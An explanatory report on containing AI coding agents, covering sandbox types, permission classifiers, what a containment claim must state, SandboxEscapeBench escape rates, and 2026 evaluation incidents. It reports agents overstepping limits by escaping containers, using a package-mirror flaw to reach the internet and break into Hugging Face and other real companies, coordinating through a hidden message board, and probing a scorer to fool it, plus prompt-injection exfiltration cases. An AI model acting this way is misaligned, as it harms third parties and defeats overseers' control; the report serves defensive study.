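# What Research on Containing AI Agents Does and Does Not Establish, and How to Report It

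## What it means to contain an AI agent, and what a containment claim must state

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs commands, edits files and calls other services, often with nobody watching each step. Containing an agent means limiting what it can do to the systems, data and people around it, mainly through sandboxes and permission layers. A sandbox separates the agent's processes, files and network from the rest of the machine and the organisation. A permission layer controls whether each action may run, using stored rules, prompts that ask a person, or a second model that approves or refuses in the person's place. Containment in the broad sense covers both, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, uses the word only for the sandbox and similar access limits, and counts the approval of actions as supervision.

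Outsiders have trouble judging the claims that companies make about containing the agents they build or run. The developer Simon Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, and that without it he cannot tell how far to trust them. Vocabulary is part of the problem, because the same word can refer to very different arrangements.

### A coding agent installs a package

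In a hypothetical example with ordinary parts, a software team runs a coding agent in a container on a shared Linux server. The container holds a working copy of one repository and a token that lets the agent push changes to it. It can reach three network destinations: the service that runs the model, the repository's host, and an internal package mirror (a server that keeps copies of public software libraries). No person approves individual actions. Stored permission rules allow routine commands, and an approval classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action in place of a person, decides the rest. The security department has asked the team to explain in writing how well this arrangement contains the agent.

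The token is a credential, a secret that a service accepts as proof that the caller has permission. Services don't usually check who is holding it, so any program in the container that can read the token can use it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends keeping credentials outside the sandbox and having a proxy, a relay server beyond the agent's reach, add them to outgoing requests. The team in the example has not done that.

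Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test, and the model concludes that a library is missing. It writes a command to install the library. At this point the command is only text, and a conventional program around the model determines whether to run it.

That program starts with the permission rules. According to the University of Vermont's *claude code permissions sandboxing*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so an allow rule cannot override a denial. When a user turns on automatic approval mode, Claude Code drops very broad allow rules, such as one covering any script that the package manager can run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explained in March 2026 that the most damaging commands would otherwise never reach the classifier.

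Anthropic's classifier next receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. By default, it makes an exception for installing packages already named in the repository's manifest, the file that lists the project's dependencies. The exception doesn't cover a library the agent picked itself, so the classifier has to weigh that command against its block rules and the developer's request.

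If the answer is yes, the package manager starts as a process inside the container. The rules and the classifier judged a piece of text before anything ran, whereas the operating system restricts the running process and every process it starts. The difference matters a lot here because packages can carry scripts that run during installation and that nobody on the team has read. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the documentation of a sandbox for shell commands, says the operating system's limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

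Finally, egress control sends network traffic leaving the sandbox, called egress, through a checkpoint, usually a proxy, that compares each destination with an allowlist of permitted ones. The mirror is on the list, so the download succeeds. If a script in the package tried to contact an unlisted address, the proxy should block it. Claude Code's built-in proxy filters by the destination's name and does not decrypt traffic, so it does not check what the agent sends to a listed address.

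Some designs do not let the agent decide whether to use the network. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a set-up phase installs the dependencies with network access, and the agent then works offline by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the service also removes stored secrets before the agent starts. Working offline is inconvenient because the agent cannot fetch a missing library halfway through a task, but it also prevents the agent from sending much anywhere.

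### Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

The container in the example is an isolation boundary, the mechanism that separates the agent from the rest of the server. NIST (2017), the US standards institute, describes application containers as operating-system virtualisation combined with software packaging. Each container has its own view of files, running programs and the network, but all containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system through which programs reach files, memory and devices. A flaw in that kernel can let a program escape its container.

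A user-space kernel is a substitute kernel that sits between a program and the host's real kernel. gVisor, an open-source example, intercepts the program's kernel requests and handles them in its own reimplementation of Linux, which runs as an ordinary application with few rights on the host. An attacker would have to break both the substitute and the real kernel, which share no code. A virtual machine runs a complete second kernel, and the processor's hardware enforces the separation. The gVisor documentation calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation but notes that they use more memory and are less efficient. Anthropic's deployment guide, however, says a virtual machine is not automatically the safer choice, because its security depends on the hypervisor (the software that runs it) and on the code that imitates devices.

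Escape benchmarks measure how often agents break through such boundaries. A stronger boundary would still leave much of the example unchanged because, according to gVisor's documentation, an attacker inside a sandbox keeps whatever access the sandbox's configuration grants. Moving the team's agent into a virtual machine would not take away its repository token.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

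Researchers were studying how to confine programs decades before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that it passed nothing to its owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough, but he judged that rule quite impractical, since even innocuous requests to the operating system can carry a signal. His weaker rule was that the customer must trust or confine any program that the confined program calls. He sorted the possible leaks into storage that an outsider can read, legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, and covert channels such as the program's effect on the machine's load. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Much of this applies to the coding agent. The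 agent calls the package mirror, so the team must trust or confine it, and the agent's commits are a legitimate output that could carry data out. The agent can also delete and alter things, a danger that Lampson set aside.

Lampson wanted a guarantee about what an arbitrary program can do, whereas much of the evidence about AI agents concerns what they usually do. Anthropic distinguishes the environment, which limits what an agent can reach, from measures applied to the model, such as training, instructions and classifiers, which shape "only what the agent tends to do". An agent cannot take a key out of a sandbox that never contained it, whether a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker causes the attempt. A tendency, by contrast, is a rate specific to the situations in which it was measured.

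In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like a routine task. In 25 runs of that prompt, the agent sent credentials out 24 times. Anthropic's model-level defences use the user's intent as their reference, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outbound traffic and on which files the agent could read would have stopped it. The result covers one prompt under one set of conditions, so it is not a general failure rate, but it does show that an agent's good behaviour in other situations cannot be treated as a boundary.

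An approval classifier is a borderline case of containment. It runs outside the agent and can block an action regardless of the agent's goal. But it is also a model that can make mistakes, so it reduces the chance that a dangerous action runs but does not eliminate it.

### Four sources of dangerous action

Anthropic's post on auto mode gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a misaligned model. The defence against all four is to block the action, but the tests for them have to differ.

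An overeager agent pursues the user's goal by means that the user would not have approved. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete remote branches that matched a pattern it had written, when the user may have meant only the local ones. A test with attackers would not find this behaviour, because no attacker is involved. Testers need everyday tasks, more access than the task requires, and a record of what the user authorised in each session, since that determines whether a deletion was acceptable.

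In an honest mistake, the agent gets a fact wrong. For example, it takes a shared database for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own. In a log, this can look the same as overeagerness. A test for honest mistakes has to control what the agent could have known, for instance by including resources whose ownership is unclear and counting how often the agent checks before acting.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a file, a web page or a tool's output, and these redirect the agent to the attacker's purpose. A test of containment against prompt injection needs an adversary, preferably one who observes each failed attack and tries again, because a fixed set of malicious texts shows only how the agent handles those texts.

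A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice. Good behavior on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that a model is aligned, since a misaligned model might behave well when observed. Anthropic reports that one of its models worked out unprompted which benchmark it was running on. Testers can learn more by instructing a capable model to escape or do damage and recording how far it gets, because this test does not depend on the model's own motives.

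Results for one source are therefore weak evidence about another. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and it reported the two error rates separately. Neither set shows how the classifier would perform against a model deliberately trying to defeat it. The list of four sources also omits the user. Anthropic's later post on containment includes misuse by the user, whether malicious or careless, alongside misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. A team with several developers giving tasks to one agent should count user misuse as a fifth source.

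### The five parts of a containment claim

To be testable and comparable with other claims, a containment claim must specify five things, none of which appear in "the agent is sandboxed": the boundary, the threat model, the resources given to the attacker or the agent, the outcome that counts as failure, and the version and date.

The word "sandboxed" does not identify a boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists six arrangements for Claude Code alone. The lightest isolates shell commands but leaves the file tools and any connected tool servers running directly on the user's machine. Another, a virtual machine, encloses a full operating system. Users of either could truthfully describe their agent as sandboxed. With the lightest arrangement, commands can by default read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. If a sandbox component is missing, Claude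 Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands with no sandbox, according to Anthropic's documentation.

A threat model describes who or what might cause harm, and with what abilities and access. A container that is good enough for one threat may be poor for another. For example, OpenAI allows users to run Codex inside a development container with the agent's own sandbox switched off, but only for trusted repositories, because a malicious project could steal anything inside the container, including Codex credentials.

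Resources are the attempts, time, tools and knowledge available to whoever is trying to cause the failure. They can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, roughly a fiftyfold increase or more.

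A containment claim must also state which outcome counts as a failure. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, to upload a user's files to an attacker's account at a permitted address. The virtual machine worked as designed, so a report that counted only escapes from it would record no failure despite the lost data.

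How a product contains its agent can change between versions while the product's name stays the same. Cowork at first ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, but Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside and left code execution inside. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code before version 1.0.111 that could let a project's code run before the user had accepted the project as trusted. A claim about "Claude Code" without a version number therefore covers versions with the flaw and versions without it.

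A report can state such conditions briefly. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, added a category for coding agents in Berlin in 2026. According to Rashidi, the rules required an entry to cross a security boundary during a common use of the agent, through content that the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a repository. The rules excluded getting the model to make forbidden statements, as well as attacks that required an unsafe or permission-less mode. A reader can tell from these rules what a successful entry demonstrated and that the contest did not test deployments without any approvals.

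Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated" and unable to affect "overall user security". This claim identifies the threat, and the surrounding text describes the boundary. But the claim puts no limit on the attacker's resources, and "overall user security" is too vague to count as an outcome. Anthropic is more careful in its documentation of the Bash sandbox, where it warns that sandboxing "is not a complete isolation boundary".

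The team with the coding agent can draft its five parts before it runs a single test:

| Part | Draft entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Boundary | A container that shares the server's kernel; a proxy that limits egress to the model service, the repository host and the package mirror; permission rules and an approval classifier for each action |
| Threat model | Overeager actions and mistakes in ordinary work; prompt injection through repository files or packages; for the container itself, also a model that is trying to get out. A developer who means harm is out of scope |
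| Resources | A fixed number of attempts per test; an attacker who can write to files and packages but has no account on the server |
| Outcome counted as failure | A process acts outside the container; the token or private code reaches anyone outside the team; the agent deletes or changes something that the task did not call for |
| Version and date | The model, the agent program, the container image, the rules and the classifier, each with its version, and the dates of the tests |

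The security department may well object to leaving out a malicious developer, because the token can push to the repository. If the exclusion is in writing, the department can object before the tests begin.

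## Testing whether the isolation boundary holds

The first entry in the team's draft is a container that shares the server's kernel. To judge it, the security department needs to know what a container separates and what it leaves shared, which is a matter of design. It also needs to know how often an agent that tries to get out succeeds, which has to be measured. A public measurement has existed since March 2026.

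### Containers, gVisor and Firecracker compared

The Linux kernel gives a container its own view of files, programs and the network, limits its memory and processor time, and withholds some administrative privileges. Container runtimes, the programs that start containers, usually also block kernel requests that normal software rarely makes. Containers still start almost as fast as normal programs and run at close to full speed. But a container shares the host's kernel, so a program inside it constantly sends requests to the same code that confines it. The operator may also have given the container a folder on the host, an extra privilege, or access to the service that manages containers.

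A gVisor sandbox still shares the hardware and the host's kernel, but far fewer requests reach that kernel than from an ordinary container. A program in the sandbox therefore can't reach a flaw in a part of the kernel that gVisor never calls. gVisor also slows programs down, because each intercepted request takes extra work. A program that mostly calculates loses little speed, but one that opens thousands of small files can become much slower. Installing packages and running tests involve many small files, so the team in the example would probably notice. Some programs don't run because they need kernel features that gVisor has not reimplemented.

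Firecracker, an open-source program from Amazon Web Services, runs very small virtual machines, often called microVMs. A program that takes over the kernel inside a microVM has still not reached the host. The microVM and the host share Firecracker itself, the processor, memory, and the part of the host's kernel that manages virtual machines. Firecracker imitates only a handful of simple devices, which leaves less code for an attacker to find flaws in. Every microVM needs memory for a second kernel and some time to boot, though much less than a conventional virtual machine. The host must support hardware virtualisation, which it may not do if it is itself a rented virtual machine. Handling files also takes more planning, because the microVM normally uses a virtual disk and not a folder on the host.

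The slowdown depends on the team's workload, so the team should time its own test suite under each option before ruling one out as too slow.

### The official advice on hypervisors

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does not consider an ordinary container a strong boundary on its own, because the kernel enforces the separation. It recommends hypervisor isolation as the minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and privileges that the program doesn't need. To follow this advice, the team could keep its container and run it inside a virtual machine.

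The NCSC's guidance on containers dates from February 2024 and is meant for businesses that run containerised applications, particularly in the cloud (LexisNexis, 2024). In August 2026 the agency issued interim advice on AI agents, which formal guidance will replace. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a four-level scale for compute isolation, ranging from an agent that runs alongside other workloads with no isolation to one that has dedicated hardware. The NCSC also warns that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in the configuration or the technical controls, and it asks organisations to use several layers of isolation and check their configurations regularly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the agency wants the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model kept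 apart where possible.

NVIDIA's red team similarly advises developers to use microVMs or full virtual machines to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's.

This advice ranks the boundaries for sound reasons, but the security department can't tell from a ranking how likely a capable agent is to escape the container the team runs.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built SandboxEscapeBench to test whether the isolation boundary holds. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced the benchmark in March 2026. Rashidi places it among six benchmarks of escape and adversarial behaviour, several of which measure something other than whether isolation holds. RedCode, for example, uses more than 4,000 test cases to record whether an agent will run or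 write code already known to be risky. SandboxEval checks whether a testing framework allows data leaks, unauthorised file changes or unwanted network access while running model-written code.

In SandboxEscapeBench, the agent gets a command line inside a container and is asked to read a file on the host, outside the container. The instructions state that the goal is to escape and that the agent has permission to try. To succeed, the agent must submit the file's contents, so scoring doesn't require a human or model to interpret what happened.

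The "host" is a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities. An agent that escapes the container is therefore still inside a second sandbox, where it cannot harm real systems. AISI calls this a sandbox within a sandbox.

Each of the 18 tasks contains a weakness that the developers put there on purpose. Four tasks concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across machines. Eight concern the container runtime and its configuration, and six concern the kernel. The weaknesses fall into a few familiar classes:

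- management services that the container can reach
- excessive privileges
- host files or processes that the container can see or change
- disclosed flaws in runtimes, orchestration software or kernels that nobody has patched

A security expert rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 5. The easiest should take an experienced professional less than ten minutes, and the hardest an hour or two. Two more experts rated the tasks independently, and no two raters differed by more than two points on any task.

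Every model makes five attempts at each task, and the developers report each success rate with a 95% Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works for small samples. Five attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate on a single task. Five successes give an interval from 0.57 to 1.00, and five failures give one from 0.00 to 0.43. A model that failed all five attempts might therefore still have a long-run success rate of 40% on that task. Pooling all 90 attempts narrows the interval a lot, but it still describes only these 18 tasks, not containers in general.

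The result estimates how often an agent escapes if a weakness of a known class is present, the agent is trying to get out, and hardly anyone is watching. To estimate the risk in a deployment, the team would also need to know how likely its container is to have such a weakness and how likely its agent is to try to escape.

### The first results

The developers first tested nine models, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an overall success rate of 0.50, with an interval from 0.40 to 0.60. It succeeded in every attempt on the two easiest levels and in 42% of attempts on the third. The much smaller GPT-5-nano had an overall success rate of about 0.10. According to the first published tables, no model solved anything on the two hardest levels.

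According to AISI, every successful escape used a publicly known weakness, which is reassuring in one respect because the agents did not discover new flaws. But the easy tasks depend on configuration mistakes that AISI considers common, particularly in developer tools and hastily built prototypes. A coding agent's container on a shared server is that kind of system.

Help Net Security's *Breaking out* made the results sound a little better than they were by reporting that the models had not solved kernel-level exploits. AISI had said only that no model solved the hardest scenarios. On one task built around a disclosed kernel flaw, GPT-5 succeeded in all five attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in four out of five.

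**Computing budget.** Each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. This pattern holds for the tasks as a group, but not necessarily for each task. On some tasks, successful attempts all used a similar number of tokens, as if the agent needed to do a minimum amount of work to succeed. Longer attempts help on these tasks. On others, the number of tokens varied widely, and many short attempts may be a better use of the same budget. The developers conclude that a tester who sees no success at 100,000 tokens should not rule out the vulnerability.

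This matters for the "resources" entry in the team's draft, which so far specifies only "a fixed number of attempts per test". The entry also needs a token limit. It should take real use into account too, because an agent that works in hundreds of sessions a week has far more chances than one that makes five attempts in a test.

**Hints.** The developers also tested GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 with a hint that told them which weakness was present. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, both models did much better with the hint, so finding the weakness seems to be a large part of the difficulty early in an attempt. With larger budgets, the hint still helped Opus 4.5, roughly doubling its success on hard tasks, but hardly helped GPT-5. This gives the team a reason to test with hints too, since an agent that can read the server's setup scripts may start with similar knowledge.

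GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but scored only 0.27 (interval 0.19 to 0.37). The developers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Some of the low score may also reflect reluctance, which a different prompt could reduce. The developers' records show that GPT-5.2 stopped using its tools before the budget ran out in 92% of its failed attempts, and about 46% of all its attempts contained language that resembled a refusal. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. The agent program was also simple, with no web search or long-term memory. The scores are therefore safer to read as a lower bound on what the models can do.

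The developers found four ways out that they had not intended. Two depended on default login settings in the test machine, and two on kernel flaws other than the planted ones. They closed all four, but even people who build escape tests professionally had initially missed them. The team can expect its own container to have gaps that the design document doesn't list.

### The revised results

The developers soon added newer models, and the results changed considerably. They wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, now "saturates the benchmark". The table below gives the revised rates for the strongest models. The last column is a count based on the published rates for each task.

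| Model | Token limit per attempt | Success rate per attempt (95% interval) | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 0.49 (0.39–0.60) | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 0.52 (0.42–0.63) | 10 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 0.66 (0.55–0.75) | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 0.68 (0.57–0.77) | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 0.64 (0.54–0.74) | 15 of 18 |
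| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 0.84 (0.76–0.91) | 18 of 18 |

The claim of saturation rests on the last column, which counts a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in five attempts. This is a much easier standard than solving it reliably. An agent with a one-in-five chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Mythos Preview had exactly that one-in-five success rate on one task. It succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts at the fourth level of difficulty but 13 of 15 at the fifth, so the experts' ratings are not a good guide to how often this model succeeds.

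The last column is the relevant one if someone can restart the agent as often as they like, because they need only one success. The rate per attempt is more relevant if the concern is a single session going wrong.

The token limit also went up fortyfold between the two rounds, so nobody can tell from the totals how much of the gap between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview comes from the model and how much from the higher limit. A like-for-like comparison would use each model's success rate at 2.5 million tokens. But the higher limit can't explain the whole gap, because Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the same limit as Mythos Preview and did clearly worse.

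For Opus 4.5, the task rates in the first version imply 44 successes in 90 attempts, or 0.49. The revised table gives 0.52, and its intervals imply 44 successes in 84 attempts, apparently because the developers left out some attempts that technical errors had interrupted. The text of the revision gives a success rate of 56% of "samples", a word that elsewhere means individual attempts. This figure is very probably the share of tasks solved at least once. The attempt counts in the table do not produce 56%, but 10 of 18 tasks does, and the text compares it with a figure of 100% for Mythos Preview that explicitly counts tasks with at least one success. A reader who mistook both figures for rates per attempt would conclude that Mythos Preview never fails.

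The developers argue that the benchmark saturated unusually fast because the score rose from 56% to 100% in less than five months. They contrast this with Cybench, a set of security challenges on which the best score rose from about 10% to 82% in roughly 18 months. The score on the developers' benchmark clearly rose, but the speed is hard to compare because one of its two results was obtained with forty times the budget of the other.

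The revised table also lists two successes in five attempts for Opus 4.5 on a kernel task of the highest difficulty, where the first version reported none. Opus 4.5 had found one of the unintended ways out on this task, so the first version may have excluded attempts that used it. If so, the original statement that no model solved the hardest scenarios was true only of the intended solutions.

### Crashed sandboxes

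In the longer attempts, agents sometimes broke their own sandbox while trying to escape and could then do nothing more, a problem the developers had not seen in the first round. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended with an unresponsive sandbox, as did 20 of the 31 failures of Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded in every attempt in which the sandbox kept working.

The developers count a crash as a failed escape because, they argue, a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and stop the agent from acting. That is reasonable if the goal is to measure whether the agent reached the protected file, but it makes the rates hard to interpret as a measure of ability. The developers acknowledge this problem at the largest budgets, where success on the harder tasks levelled off and they cannot say whether the models had reached their limit or the containers had stopped working.

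The team should add "the server stops responding" to the draft's list of failures and give the number of crashes separately in the test report. In 18 of the 75 crashes that an automated scan identified, the virtual machine acting as the host stopped responding. (The scan's total probably includes a fifth new model, because the four in the table account for only 68.) On the team's shared server, the same kind of crash would interrupt everyone else's work. The agent would have affected something outside its container without reading a file there, and the benchmark would still record a success for the defence.

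### Patched containers, virtual machines and monitored systems

The developers recommend that anyone building agents treat plain Docker isolation, the most common form of container, as insufficient by default. Their data support this for badly configured or unpatched containers, which the newest models tested exploit most of the time. Because every task has a planted weakness, the data don't show how often an agent would escape from a container that is up to date and tightly configured. The case against relying on such a container comes mainly from the argument behind the NCSC's advice, that a single new flaw in the shared kernel could let an agent escape.

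A test for unknown flaws would be harder to design and interpret. If the agent failed, the tester could not tell whether the agent had missed a flaw or none existed. If it succeeded, the result would be clear, but the tester would have to report a new vulnerability and the maintainers would have to fix it.

There is even less evidence about virtual machines. As of October 2026, no public benchmark appears to report how often AI agents escape from a hypervisor such as the one behind Firecracker, or from gVisor. In SandboxEscapeBench, the outer virtual machine contained the agents, but the file they wanted was inside it, so they had no reason to break out. The result is therefore not even indirect evidence that virtual machines hold. The virtual machine's crashes are not evidence against the hypervisor either, since they were typically caused by an attack on the kernel inside the machine. The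 design of virtual machines and long experience with human attackers are good reasons to prefer them, but they have not yet had a comparable public test against agents.

The benchmark also leaves out most of what surrounds a production system. The developers warn against reading their rates as the likelihood that an agent would compromise a defended environment. There, an alert might stop an attempt after the first suspicious command, and the agent would not normally have instructions to escape. Real deployments might be riskier than the test in some respects, for example if the agent has better tools or a person helping it.

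An agent can also do harm without escaping, as the Cowork upload showed. After an incident in its own cyber tests in July 2026, AISI said that the model had not escaped its sandbox, since the testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

The team can inspect the container for excessive privileges, shared host files and reachable management services, and keep the kernel and runtime patched. These steps address the classes of weakness that agents have been shown to exploit. The team can then run an escape test on a copy of its own configuration, inside a separate virtual machine, with the same model and a stated token limit. If no attempt succeeds, the result is evidence about that configuration and token limit, but not about flaws that become public later.

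Putting the container inside a microVM would protect the rest of the server if the shared kernel failed. If the team does this, it should report that the escape test covered only the container, and that its confidence in the microVM's isolation is based on the design and on expert advice.

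## Checking what an isolated agent can still reach

If the team put its container inside a microVM, the agent would still connect to the model service, the repository's host and the package mirror. Each of these runs outside the microVM and has its own network access and users. An escape test doesn't measure an agent's reach, which is everything the agent can read, change or contact, directly or through another system.

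A package mirror can greatly extend an agent's reach, as OpenAI learned in July 2026. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests in containers that had no direct internet connection and got their software from an internal mirror, as the team's container does. The agents used a previously unknown flaw in the mirror to reach the public internet, and some of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

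### How to trace an agent's reach

The team should start by listing everything the agent can contact, including folders and services on the same machine as well as network addresses. It should build the list by trying connections from inside the container, including some that should fail, because a design document records only the agent's intended access, which may differ from its actual access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that had internet access even though Anthropic had told its models they did not. Neither Anthropic nor the company that had built the tests noticed the error for months.

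For each system the agent can contact, the team then asks what that system can contact, start or store. For example, a mirror that fetches packages from public registries has internet access, and the agent can send it requests. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it can end up using its own rights for somebody who lacks them. Two agents that can read and write to the same storage can exchange messages even if neither can connect to the other. The team follows each chain until it reaches a system that can't pass anything on. If the chain leads to a system that somebody else runs, the team may have to stop there and record that it couldn't trace the chain further.

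Finally, the team should record whose authority each credential carries, who issued it, which systems accept it, what it allows there, who else has a copy and when it expires. Shared credentials need particular scrutiny. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login for the mirror. Agents used it to leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw. In June, a flaw in the mirror allowed them to turn the same login into administrator rights.

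Such a list covers only the credentials the team knows about. Once OpenAI's agents were on the internet, they also used credentials that strangers had accidentally published, including 14 for Hugging Face accounts. Nobody could have listed those beforehand. If an agent has open internet access, the team can't list everything it can reach and should say so.

### The package mirror and the repository token

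For the coding agent, a first version of the list might look like this:

| Contact | What it can reach, start or store | Whose authority it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Public package registries; storage that other machines read from | The mirror's own network access, and the login that the container uses |
| Repository host | Automated builds that start after a push; every developer who downloads the code | The account that issued the token |
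| Model service | The provider's systems, including other customers' accounts | The owner of the key that the agent program uses |

The mirror should worry the team most. The egress proxy checks the container's connection to the mirror, which is on the allowlist, but not the mirror's own connections. If the mirror has no copy of a package, it normally fetches one from a public registry.

Keeping the mirror patched is necessary but may not be enough. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that somebody had taken control of its mirror, a product called Artifactory. OpenAI took the mirror offline and rebuilt it without the shared login and with the known weak points blocked. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents used a different flaw to reach the internet through the rebuilt mirror, which still had an internet connection.

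It would be safer to give agents a separate mirror that holds only approved packages and has no outbound connection. A person, or a job that the agent can't influence, would add new packages. An unknown flaw in this mirror might still let an agent damage it or tamper with packages, but would not give the agent a direct route to the internet. The agent would have to wait whenever it needs an unapproved library.

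Shared storage is harder to eliminate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages. Artifactory, the package repository manager, was not explicitly designed to hide one user's activity from another. If the team runs several agents at once, it should give each its own package mirror or assume they can communicate.

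The token may also let the agent run code outside the container, because many repository hosts start an automated build whenever somebody pushes a change. The build machine may have access to secrets that the team kept out of the container. The team should check whether the agent's pushes start builds, and run builds of its branches without secrets until a person has reviewed the change.

The check should also cover who created the agent's access token. If a developer issued it from a personal account, the host might accept it for every repository the developer can change, and would record the agent's actions under the developer's name. A short-lived token for a single repository, issued to an account that only the agent uses, is much easier to describe in a containment claim.

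The model service is less of a worry in this respect, but the allowlist offers limited protection there too because, as in the Cowork upload, a proxy that checks only the address can't distinguish the team's account from an attacker's.

### The 2026 evaluation incidents

The OpenAI case was one of several that became public in the summer of 2026. All of them happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to attack a practice target. The testers had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, to measure what the models could do without them.

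Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and records. Anthropic's tests ran in environments built by Irregular, which creates security evaluations for AI developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described its own case in its *Incident Report*.

| Tester | Internet access | Size of the tests or review | Activity against real systems | First detection |
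|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None directly, but agents could use the package mirror | Tens of thousands of agents launched | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Open by mistake | 141,006 runs in the first review | Four incidents in seven runs, the earliest in January | Anthropic's own reviews, in July and August |
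| AISI | Open on purpose | 122 runs of seven models | 19 actions in 10 runs, 25–28 July | AISI's security monitoring, 28 July |

The counts refer to agents, runs and single actions, so dividing one column by another does not give rates that a reader can compare.

**An unknown flaw in a permitted service.** OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack a program through one specified weakness. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent got out through an unknown flaw in the mirror. The rule against direct connections worked as intended, but it didn't protect against a service that was allowed to make its own connections.

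The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents involved to an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and about 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly 1,200 agents used the improvised message board in the mirror and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

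Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

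Anthropic told its models in every prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but access had been left open by mistake. It also did not tell them which systems they were allowed to attack. In one test, the made-up target company had the same name as a real one. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public Python package registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model compromised one company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was real.

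Those three incidents account for six runs. Anthropic later found a seventh, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Other developers had similar trouble. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 4 August that two outside testers, AISI and Irregular, had reported incidents involving its models. In the Irregular incident, according to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, a misconfigured test gave a model internet access, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model attacked the real website. Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked a third-party system, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), and it too blamed a misconfiguration by an outside testing company. Counting affected developers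 could easily overestimate the number of separate causes, since one tester's mistake can affect several of its customers.

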